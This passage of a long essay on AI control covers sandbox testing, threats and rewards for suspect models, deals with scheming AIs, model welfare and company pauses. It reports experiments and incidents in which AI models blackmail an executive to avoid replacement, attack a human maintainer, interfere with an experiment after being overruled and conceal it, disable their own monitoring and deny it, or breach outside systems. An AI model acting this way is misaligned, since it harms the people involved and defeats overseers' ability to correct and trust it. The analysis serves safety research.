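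It is harder to establish whether the tester is really trying. Suppose a developer has a model test its sandbox. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the sandbox has a hole the model could use, and that a thorough search would find such a hole 90% of the time. If the model reports nothing and the developer is certain that the model searched honestly, the chance of a hole falls to about 6%. If there is a 30% chance that the model would hide what it found, the chance of a hole falls only to about 20%. Searching for much longer, until an honest search would find a hole 99.9% of the time, would cut the 6% to less than 0.1% but the 20% only to 17%, because a longer search doesn't make the model less likely to hide what it finds.

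A developer can reduce this doubt by adding human testers or models from other companies, which will certainly try to find holes but may be less capable than its own model. Using them alongside its own model is better than using either alone, but a hole that only the developer's model could find might still be missed if that model is holding back.

Realistic tests also have drawbacks. A copy of an AI company's whole network would be expensive, and nobody knows in advance which details of the original an attacker might exploit. Testing on the real network could cause damage. Carlsmith suggests splitting a feared escape route into steps and testing each one separately on the real system, so that succeeding at one step doesn't let the AI escape. As with a monitor's misses, the steps may not be independent, since one stolen password might be enough to complete them all. The method also covers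 only the routes that somebody has thought of.

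## Threats, rewards and the treatment of suspect systems

Monitoring, restriction and hardening make a rogue action more likely to fail. A developer can also make failure worse for the AI by threatening to retrain, delete or replace it if it misbehaves, or make cooperation more attractive by offering it something it wants. Both approaches work only on an AI that weighs consequences and believes what the developer tells it.

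### Certainty and severity

In a 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence. One likely reason is that many offenders act on impulse or give little weight to years far in the future.

An AI may not share those habits. If it judges penalties strictly by expected loss, a 10% chance of losing 100 units is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of losing 20, so severe penalties could deter it better than they deter people. But better detection still has an advantage over harsher penalties, because it also shows the developer what to repair.

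Copying weakens the comparison further. A thief who goes to prison is the same person who would have spent the money. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and deletes the one it catches, the other 999 still have the same aims. If the deleted copy cared about some result in the world and not about its own survival, it has lost very little. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), recounts in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that during the Hugging Face incident one agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and agents running out of budget were told to run experiments that would help the rest. Suleyman calls this self-sacrifice. "Permadeath" is a term from video games, so its use may be weak evidence of how the agents regarded deletion, but they don't seem to have valued their own survival above the task.

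A developer can instead threaten to retrain or withdraw every copy of the model. An AI with long-term aims has more reason to care about that threat, but also more reason to act before the developer can carry it out. A model that starts each conversation afresh also learns of earlier penalties only if someone mentions them in the prompt or training data, whereas people hear about punishments from neighbours and the news.

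Retraining and withdrawal are not always threats. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* uses "threat" only for things a developer does mainly because the AI dislikes them, hoping to influence its choices. By that standard, a developer that retrains a faulty model to fix it is not punishing the model, even if the model would rather stay as it is. A rough test is whether the developer would still take the action if the AI didn't mind.

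### When a model expects to be replaced

The best-known evidence that threats can backfire comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave 16 leading models jobs at fictional companies, with harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

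In Anthropic's tests of models facing replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models did it even when their replacement would pursue the same goal. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the models stopped. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) took the results as a warning to developers of autonomous agents.

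Critics pointed out that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained little besides the threat and the means of resisting it, which encouraged the model to connect them. The researchers had also removed the ethical ways to respond. Anthropic acknowledged both problems. Claude Opus 4 often wrote that it was in a test, and it resorted to blackmail in only 6.5% of those runs, compared with 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real. The 96% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would resort to blackmail in a real workplace. Comparing the runs with and without the threat is more informative, because the inbox was equally contrived in both.

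A less artificial case came in 2026, when a volunteer who maintained the plotting library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code. Nobody had threatened the agent with deletion, but it published a personal attack on the volunteer to make him change his mind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a real-world warning in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

Several newer models do much better on the original scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* reports tests of 22 models from nine developers. The instructions varied in whether they told the model that people were watching. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the harmful action in 0–1% of runs in every condition, including when they were told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 100% in a scenario where the harmful action leads to someone's death. The low rates without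 monitoring suggest that fear of detection did not restrain the OpenAI and Anthropic models, unless they suspected that someone was watching anyway.

However, developers had known about these scenarios for a year, and newer models could have read about them in training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training directly on similar cases improved a model's score on the test but not its results on separate audits. Training against detected misbehaviour may also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Broader training, such as having the model advise people on ethical dilemmas, worked better in Anthropic's experiments.

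### Somewhere to complain

Employees who object to a decision can often take it to a manager, a union or a court. In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested a similar arrangement for AI, using safeguards that companies had developed against human insiders. She ran the blackmail scenario 66,600 times across ten models, comparing several measures with doing nothing. One measure gave the model an outside channel for raising concerns, with a guaranteed pause and independent review if it used the channel.

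The channel cut the average rate of blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%, and adding emailed bulletins about company rules reduced it to 0.85%. These are large effects for a measure that is easy to implement, but the channel also removed one of the contrived features of the original experiment, the lack of an acceptable way to respond. The result may mainly show that models usually take a legitimate option when they have one. That would still be useful to a developer, since many real workplaces don't offer an AI one.

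The guaranteed pause is harder to copy. A scheming AI could complain whenever the developer tried to replace it, because the pause would delay its replacement. A developer could limit this by fixing the length of the pause and stopping the model's other work during the review, so that the AI would get a hearing without gaining extra opportunity to act.

Letting a model object may not prevent it from interfering if its objection is overruled. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company in which the model had objected that an experiment would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had overruled the objection and restricted where the model could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run. The ten other models hid nothing in 200 runs, but each openly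 overrode the staff in at least two of its 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for a scenario that would produce failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. This is not a controlled comparison with Gomez's channel either, because the scenarios differ in many ways. Still, a developer should not expect every model that has a right to complain to accept being overruled. Open interference is also a problem, but staff can at least see and reverse it.

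### The case against punishment

Carlsmith considers deliberate threats against AIs a bad idea, partly on moral grounds. He expects some AI systems to be *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He already finds it troubling that a developer creates such a system, shapes its aims, limits its options and puts it to work. Threatening it as well seems especially disturbing to him if it has no fair way to refuse the work. He thinks punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to one another. It should be limited, humane and proportionate, and should take account of the offender's circumstances and state of mind. Given the history of criminal justice, he doubts that even those standards are high enough.

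Carlsmith's practical argument does not depend on whether AIs have feelings. Carrying out a threat means making things worse for another agent after the threat has failed, when the only reason left to do so is to keep future threats believable. He thinks this could lead to some of the worst futures imaginable if the agents are very powerful. He would rather people did not introduce threats into their dealings with AIs, since those AIs might one day be able to make threats of their own.

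One could object to Carlsmith's advice that human societies rely on threats all the time, and that most are better for having police and courts. He admits that the game theory is complicated. But a developer gives up little by following his advice, because it still has to stop, repair or withdraw an AI that misbehaves, and any AI that wants to keep working towards its aims already has reason to dislike that. An extra penalty would mostly make failure worse for an AI that is not much moved by failure anyway.

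Carlsmith is more open to withholding benefits. If your plumber tries to steal from you, hurting him is different from no longer paying him. The line between harming an AI and withholding a benefit from it depends on what the AI was entitled to expect, so a developer has to decide early what it owes every system and what it offers only for good behaviour.

### What a reward has to do

Rewarding cooperation avoids most of these objections, but it works only under certain conditions. Carlsmith discusses five.

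A reward gives an AI little reason to cooperate if it could easily seize control and take whatever the developer was offering, and more. Offering to pay someone for help likewise makes little difference if he could easily take the money, unless he dislikes stealing. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker systems. But even a powerful AI may accept an offer if it wants something soon, because taking over takes time.

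The AI must also want the reward, and a developer who suspects it of hiding its aims may not know what it wants. The developer can ask, or guess and see how the AI responds. It can also offer things that are useful for many purposes, such as computing power or a say in what happens to future copies of the model. What the AI does with such a reward can reveal its aims, for example if it claims that it only wants to help users but spends free computing time on something bizarre. But computing time also gives the AI more resources, so a developer that relies on restricting the AI has to keep the reward inside a well-guarded environment.

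The reward must also benefit an AI more if it cooperates than if it goes rogue. The developer can sometimes achieve this without knowing which AIs cooperated. Legal protection for all AIs, for example, would be worth more to those that leave the legal order standing than to one that overthrows it. A developer can also reward a result it can check. An AI that admits it deliberately did badly on a test can prove this by doing the test properly.

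The AI must believe that the developer will deliver the promised reward. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that this is difficult because people control much of what an AI sees, so it has little independent evidence of their intentions. Developers also present AIs with fake opportunities to misbehave, which gives a sensible AI reason to suspect that any generous offer is another test. In one experiment, Anthropic offered to deploy a model as thanks for revealing its real goal, and to let it spend at least three-fifths of its time coding. As far as Carlsmith knows, the company never did so.

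He suggests that developers keep their promises, create public records that are hard to fake, and reserve a communication channel in which nobody ever lies to the AI. A more capable AI should also be better at recognising an honest offer, and here, unlike in a test, the developer wants it to see the truth.

Finally, the offer must be large enough. If an AI would cooperate for a guaranteed $1,000 of computing time but thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of being paid, the developer has to offer about $4,000, assuming that the AI values twice as much computing time twice as highly. Another group of AIs that wants its help might also make a better offer. The paperclip-loving AI described earlier would accept only an offer of more than half the universe. Forethought adds that such an offer would be hard to believe, and that paying it might leave the AI in a good position to seize even more.

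AIs with modest desires are much cheaper to pay, but trust matters more with them because a developer can't make up for distrust by offering more. If an AI has no use for more than $1,000 of computing time and sees a one-in-four chance of being paid, any offer of computing time, even $4,000, is worth at most a quarter of what a certain $1,000 would be worth to it.

### Deals with early schemers

Julian Stastny and colleagues at Redwood Research turned these ideas into a concrete proposal in 2025. They imagine a misaligned AI in March 2028 that is not capable enough to take over. It does most of its work well but quietly undermines research that might expose it. The company never discovers this, and in December it deploys a successor, also misaligned, that can do all of the company's AI research. This eventually leads to an AI takeover. The early AI never attempted a takeover, but it could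 have warned people.

In the proposed deal, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops undermining the research, and reports any security weaknesses it knows about. In return, the company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI can direct how the foundation spends the money, as long as the use is not harmful. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept the deal. To check, they would also need the model's weights and records of what it did. The delay would make the deal unattractive to an AI that wants its reward immediately.

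The foundation helps with trust because the AI doesn't have to rely only on the company that wants its secrets. But an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue, and the law may not firmly bind the trustees to serve a misaligned AI. Stastny and colleagues would therefore also choose trustees who care about the job. Even discussing terms is risky for the AI, because the company can keep whatever it learns, while the AI normally forgets the conversation. Stastny and colleagues want the company to promise compensation for anything the AI reveals.

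*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends smaller deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the AI doesn't have to trust a promise about the distant future. That seems the better place to start, because a company that wants information about a security hole can confirm the hole is real, provide the agreed computing time the same week, and build a reputation for keeping its promises. Such deals are less suited to securing a scheming AI's good behaviour over several years, which is harder to check and probably worth more.

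Another difficulty is that the deal must still bind the AI when it is working on other tasks, and a model that agrees to terms in one conversation won't remember them in the next. Stastny and colleagues would prefer to solve this by training the model on documents about the agreement, including some that it has written. It is an open question whether this would work on a scheming AI, and developers could begin to study it with models they have deliberately trained to underperform.

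Paying for confessions may also attract false ones. A model that has read about such deals might claim to be a schemer when it isn't, perhaps because it has slipped into playing a character. Stastny and colleagues would therefore pay only AIs that are actually scheming and able to help. A commenter on the Redwood Research proposal added that a confession alone would not convince sceptics, and suggested paying a little for an admission and more for strong evidence. A company would also learn far more from the evidence than from the admission about whether its model is dangerous.

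Bargaining with an AI system requires only that its behaviour change reliably when a credible offer changes, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Some people object to the whole idea of bargaining with software. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes that a deal normally requires someone who wants something, so it is hard to discuss deals with AI without treating it like a person. But a developer can test whether offers change the system's behaviour without settling whether it wants anything, and loses very little if they don't.

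### Contracts and property

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the law to make cooperation worthwhile. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and misaligned AIs of about human ability would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. People could switch off or retrain the AIs at any time, and the AIs would know it. Each side would therefore do better by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

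Their solution is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as the law already does for companies. People and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both sides, and either side would lose the gains from future trades if it attacked the other. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many countries give animals, would have little effect in their model because it gives neither side a continuing stake in the other's survival.

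The argument's weakness is that trade keeps the peace only while each side needs the other. An AI that could do all human work more cheaply would have less and less to gain from trading with people. A suspect AI that owned property could also use it to pay for servers, staff and lobbyists, which restrictions are meant to keep out of its reach. A company's owner is usually a person whom a court can fine or imprison, but a court trying to penalise an AI would face the same difficulties as a developer trying to deter it.

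A limited version may be more practical. The foundation in the Redwood proposal could hold money for an AI without giving the AI free control of it, and courts could enforce the foundation's duties without recognising the AI as a person. This would give the AI something to lose while keeping its spending under human supervision. It would do less than legal rights to reassure an AI that distrusts people in general, and that distrust is the problem Salib and Goldstein want legal rights to solve.

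### The dispute over model welfare

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, effective November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the ban as covering "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban applies only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing. Anthropic will enforce it mainly by having Claude end the conversation, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). Anthropic had introduced that ability earlier as a precaution that took little effort, while saying it was highly uncertain about its models' moral status (ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*).

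Suleyman thinks such concern is mistaken and dangerous. He argues that AIs are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. He objects most to Claude's training. Anthropic trains Claude using a document that sets out the character it wants Claude to have and describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. A model trained on that document will naturally express the same uncertainty, so the model's statements of uncertainty are not evidence that it has interests. Suleyman thinks a highly capable AI is already hard to control, and that one that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He has since said that Microsoft would not adopt similar protections, and that he would oppose them as long as he held his job (EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026)).

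The document is Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Carlsmith is one of its two lead authors and Karnofsky contributed to it, so two of the main advocates of constraint discussed here helped write the text that Suleyman considers a threat to constraint.

Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself prove little when its developer trained it to make them. His argument about control is plausible but harder to assess. In the experiment with the overruled objection, the dispute was about another model's welfare, and every model tested sometimes interfered without permission. That supports him to some extent, because a model that cares about AI welfare may act on that concern against instructions. But the results don't clearly show that Anthropic's training is the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Opus 4.7 in only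 two. Google's model hid its interference most often.

Models also tried to protect themselves before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. In the 2025 experiments, systems from several companies resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Training a model to say it has no interests might not remove such behaviour, and might only stop the model from telling anyone about it. Suleyman could reply that encouraging a model to think about its interests makes the behaviour more likely. To settle this, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the disputed passages and compare how they behave when people overrule them.

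His criticism applies poorly to the cruelty ban, which limits what customers may do. Ending an abusive conversation does not prevent Anthropic from monitoring, retraining or shutting down the model. The criticism would apply better to a rule that let a model refuse retraining. Stastny and colleagues think wider concern about AI welfare has a safety benefit, because it makes people more likely to keep their promises to AIs. A developer could get that benefit through its own conduct, without teaching its models that they have rights.

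### Suspects that did nothing wrong

Any developer that investigates its models will sometimes suspect one that is not scheming. If it responds harshly, it may discard a good system and wrong a being that can suffer. Harsh responses to innocent systems also weaken deterrence, because an AI has less reason to behave well if good behaviour doesn't protect it.

Suppose a company withdraws 90% of the models that undermine its work and, by mistake, 5% of those that don't. Undermining the work then raises a model's risk of withdrawal by 85 percentage points. After a frightening incident, the company lowers its standard of proof and withdraws 95% of the guilty models and 50% of the innocent ones. Undermining the work now raises the risk by only 45 percentage points. If 50 out of 1,000 models were guilty, the company would withdraw about 48 guilty models and 475 innocent ones, compared with 45 guilty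 and 48 innocent under the old standard.

No company has that many models, but the same reasoning applies to its policy towards the few it has. An AI that expects the company to treat it as a schemer whatever it does has little to gain from cooperating. If it finds that reporting its own mistakes counts against it, it has reason to stop. If the company retrains a model to remove aims the model never had, the company may damage a good system and then take the change in behaviour as proof that its suspicion was correct.

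A developer can avoid much of this by applying the same measures to every model. An honest bookkeeper loses little if her firm requires a second signature on every large payment, but a great deal if it dismisses her over a rumour. Similarly, a well-meaning AI can still do most of its work under monitoring and limited permissions. If the developer has particular grounds for concern about a model, it can pause the model or move it to less sensitive work while investigating, then restore the model's access if the concern proves unfounded.

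Deletion can't be undone, so a developer that withdraws a suspect model should normally keep its weights and the relevant records. With better tools, the developer may later discover that the suspicion was wrong, or that the model was scheming in a way nobody had understood. Storage costs little compared with training, and an AI that expects its case to be reviewed later has less reason to treat withdrawal as final. But the developer also has to protect the stored weights from theft.

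## Whether a developer would act on a warning

The safeguards described so far, except for barriers that block an action, only help if people respond to them. Someone has to raise an alarm, someone has to judge that it is real, engineers have to find the cause, and the company has to repair the model, withdraw it or stop the work.

A weakness at any of these steps limits what the others achieve. Suppose a company's monitor catches 72% of serious problems, as in the earlier example, and staff recognise 80% of those alarms as real. They find the true cause in 70% of the cases they recognise, and persuade the company to act in 80% of the cases they understand. The company would then fix about 32% of its serious problems. If the monitor caught 95%, the company would still fix only about 43%.

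A company can stop first and look for the cause later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alarms works this way, so the people who want to continue have to justify it. But before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had resumed its tests without knowing the extent of the problem.

### Judging the alarm

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) warns against reading scheming into thin evidence. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

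Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in the work on scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then presented those answers as a warning that models may hide their abilities. The result could equally show that models follow instructions. In some shutdown tests, researchers gave the model contradictory instructions to finish a set of problems and to shut down. They could test the same conflict in a harmless setting by telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If its recommendations vary there too, the shutdown result may have little to do with self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, but they want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions and spell out what would be evidence of scheming.

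The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this criticism, because nobody invented a scenario for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the servers were real. But investigators still have to infer from an agent's actions why it took them. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

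A company can act on a warning before it knows whether a model is scheming. If a day's pause costs $1 million and a breach would cost $200 million, a pause that would prevent the breach is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 0.5%. Withdrawing a product at a cost of $100 million would need a chance above 50%. The standards of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues propose suit a public claim that a model schemes, but a company that applied them to every pause would usually act too late. OpenAI could therefore limit what its agents were allowed to change without deciding whether they were scheming. It would need a better explanation of their behavior before retraining them, because the right repair depends on the cause.

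OpenAI used a low standard of evidence in August. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from a few days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this within a day. That standard works for an ability because further tests can usually settle whether the model has it. It would not work for a model's aims, because no developer can yet rule out that a capable model is scheming, and a developer that stopped whenever it couldn't rule this out would never resume.

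Safety cases are a more workable standard because they only need to show that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A company could state in its safety case which observations would defeat the argument. If one occurred, staff would not first have to debate whether it mattered.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

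Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a routine for detecting warning signs in a model and acting on them. The developer audits the model several times during training, using many largely independent methods. Some examine the model's internal workings, and others prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer quickly looks for an approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes whatever seems to have caused the fault, and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and looks for a cause again if a serious warning sign appears.

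The routine assumes that the company will arrive at a model without warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either assumption. It also accepts that this approach largely gives up on principled arguments for safety that would justify high confidence.

If a company retrains until a model passes its audits, how much it should trust that model depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the company will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty produces an aligned model, the company will need about ten, and the model that passes has a 49% chance of being misaligned. A company whose first nine models failed should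 trust its tenth much less than a company whose first model passed, even if both models passed the same audits.

That calculation assumes that the audits stay as good as they were. Each time a company changes its training to pass them, it may also select for faults that they miss. Anthropic thinks a company with a full set of excellent, varied audit methods might be able to do this thousands of times without weakening them much, whereas one with only two or three might ruin them in a handful of attempts. It suggests testing the audits by having researchers who know every method try to build a misaligned model that passes. If they succeed, the audits need more work, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

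The essay distinguishes between fixing the cause of misalignment and hiding its early signs. Suppose a badly designed reward has taught a model to cheat on coding tasks. The company can redesign the reward and retrain the model from a point before it learned to cheat. Or it can keep the current model and penalise any cheating the monitor detects. Both would reduce the number of alarms, but, as in *Fixed or just hidden?*, the penalty may only teach the model to hide its cheating. Summerfield and colleagues mention an experiment that supports this concern, in which models under pressure not to reveal cheating in their written reasoning seem to have learned to omit their intentions from that reasoning.

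A company can check whether a repair removed the fault or only reduced the alarms. It can keep some tests out of the repair process and run them afterwards, since a model without the fault should pass those too. It can also train a small model with the suspected cause put back in. If the fault returns, the company has probably found the right cause, and it has the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues find missing elsewhere. A fall in the alarms that prompted the repair is much weaker evidence, because the repair was designed to reduce them.

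Repairs can also be incomplete or expensive. When Anthropic found signs of cheating in unfinished versions of Claude 3.7, its changes to training only partly removed them. Rewinding may mean discarding much of an expensive training run. The essay also acknowledges that the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave a developer enough time.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky was asked how capable an AI would have to be before Anthropic halted development. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he said that capability alone would not decide it. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If it might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody was sure, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Governments and competitors might be moved to act, or they might dismiss the pause and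 carry on. OpenAI's unexplained cases suggest that many warnings will be uncertain, and on Karnofsky's view the response to them would then depend as much on politics as on the model.

A year later, two companies had to decide.

| When | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
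| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Its written policy had already committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and that commitment seems to have had some effect. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for problems in smaller runs.

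OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers the second pause, which lasted 11 days and began the day an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. That was a strong response to a small breach, and very different from the company's response to the first signs of trouble in early summer.

Anthropic's record is less consistent. In February it softened an earlier commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), less than three weeks after it had disclosed break-ins by its own models. In November it delayed pretraining, though no incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted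 in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

Karnofsky helped develop the safety policies that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI adopted, and he says that he and METR never intended them mainly as promises to pause unilaterally. METR's original materials let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, as long as it was open about this and met some other conditions. Because of this exception, a promise to pause is weakest under strong competition.

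In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's November report *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or reported it late, the people responsible for the portal had no warning to act on for about three months.

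In late November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" is vague, but the report suggests that warnings do reach people inside these companies, who disagree about what to do. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is correct, because a company often gives its internal models the widest access.

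### What safety costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. The total computing used during development would rise by a smaller percentage. If monitored inference made up half of that total, for example, the rise would be 10%.

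Safety work also takes staff from other projects. The more than 100 technical employees whom Anthropic moved to safety-related work came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, according to Rojas. Those teams advance the frontier, so the company diverted some of its scarcest labour.

It is harder to judge how much the lost time matters. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and its median estimate was two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can presumably start with better methods and recover most of the lost time.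 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic's security team gets at least six more weeks to prepare before this particular model exists, which helps them constrain it. But everyone else gets only a few more days before AI with dangerous capabilities arrives, which is hardly enough time for a hospital to install a security update.

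Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This gives people time to find faults before the model can affect its successors. Lifland expects that if Anthropic continued this as AI research accelerates, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

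*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait again. Researchers carry on with the previous model during each wait, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's.

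### Cheap measures or binding rules

Karnofsky thinks a company can get large safety benefits without giving up much if it does the difficult development work first. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of research before it could compete with coal. Once a safety measure is practical and takes few resources, rivals can copy it without falling behind.

Karnofsky's other comparison is with farm animal welfare campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners found it much easier to get companies to promise cage-free eggs than to get governments to pass laws, because the change cost the companies little and even ten protesters were bad publicity. He accepts that this approach improves a situation without making it good.

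His argument has force because one developer's constraints don't limit another developer's AI. For example, five developers might each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster.

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 41% |
| One halves its risk | 38% |
| All five cut their risk by a fifth | 34% |
| All five halve their risk | 23% |

A modest measure that all five companies adopt does more good here than a strong measure that only one adopts. Strong measures at all five would do far more good, but they are probably too burdensome for every company to adopt voluntarily.

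Amodei says good practices can spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, in which case copying them would not be enough.

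Critics of the voluntary approach want governments to compel companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

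The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) expresses a common view of this pressure, that every company would like to slow down but none can risk going first. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks many of those involved don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If he is right, an agreement among willing companies would leave out the ones that most need to change. This supports passing laws as well as adopting measures that burden companies little, and he agrees that the risk cannot become really low without an important role for government policy. He differs from critics like Karpf mainly over how much companies can achieve before governments act.

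Cheap measures also suit some parts of the response better than others. Companies may well copy an inexpensive monitor or a better way of finding the cause of a fault. Stopping is expensive almost by definition, and it gives an advantage to whoever carries on. Two competitors each stopped something in 2026, but both pauses were short and limited. Anthropic has said that a wider pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

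National laws have a similar weakness, since they do not bind foreign developers. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

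### What the law requires of internal use

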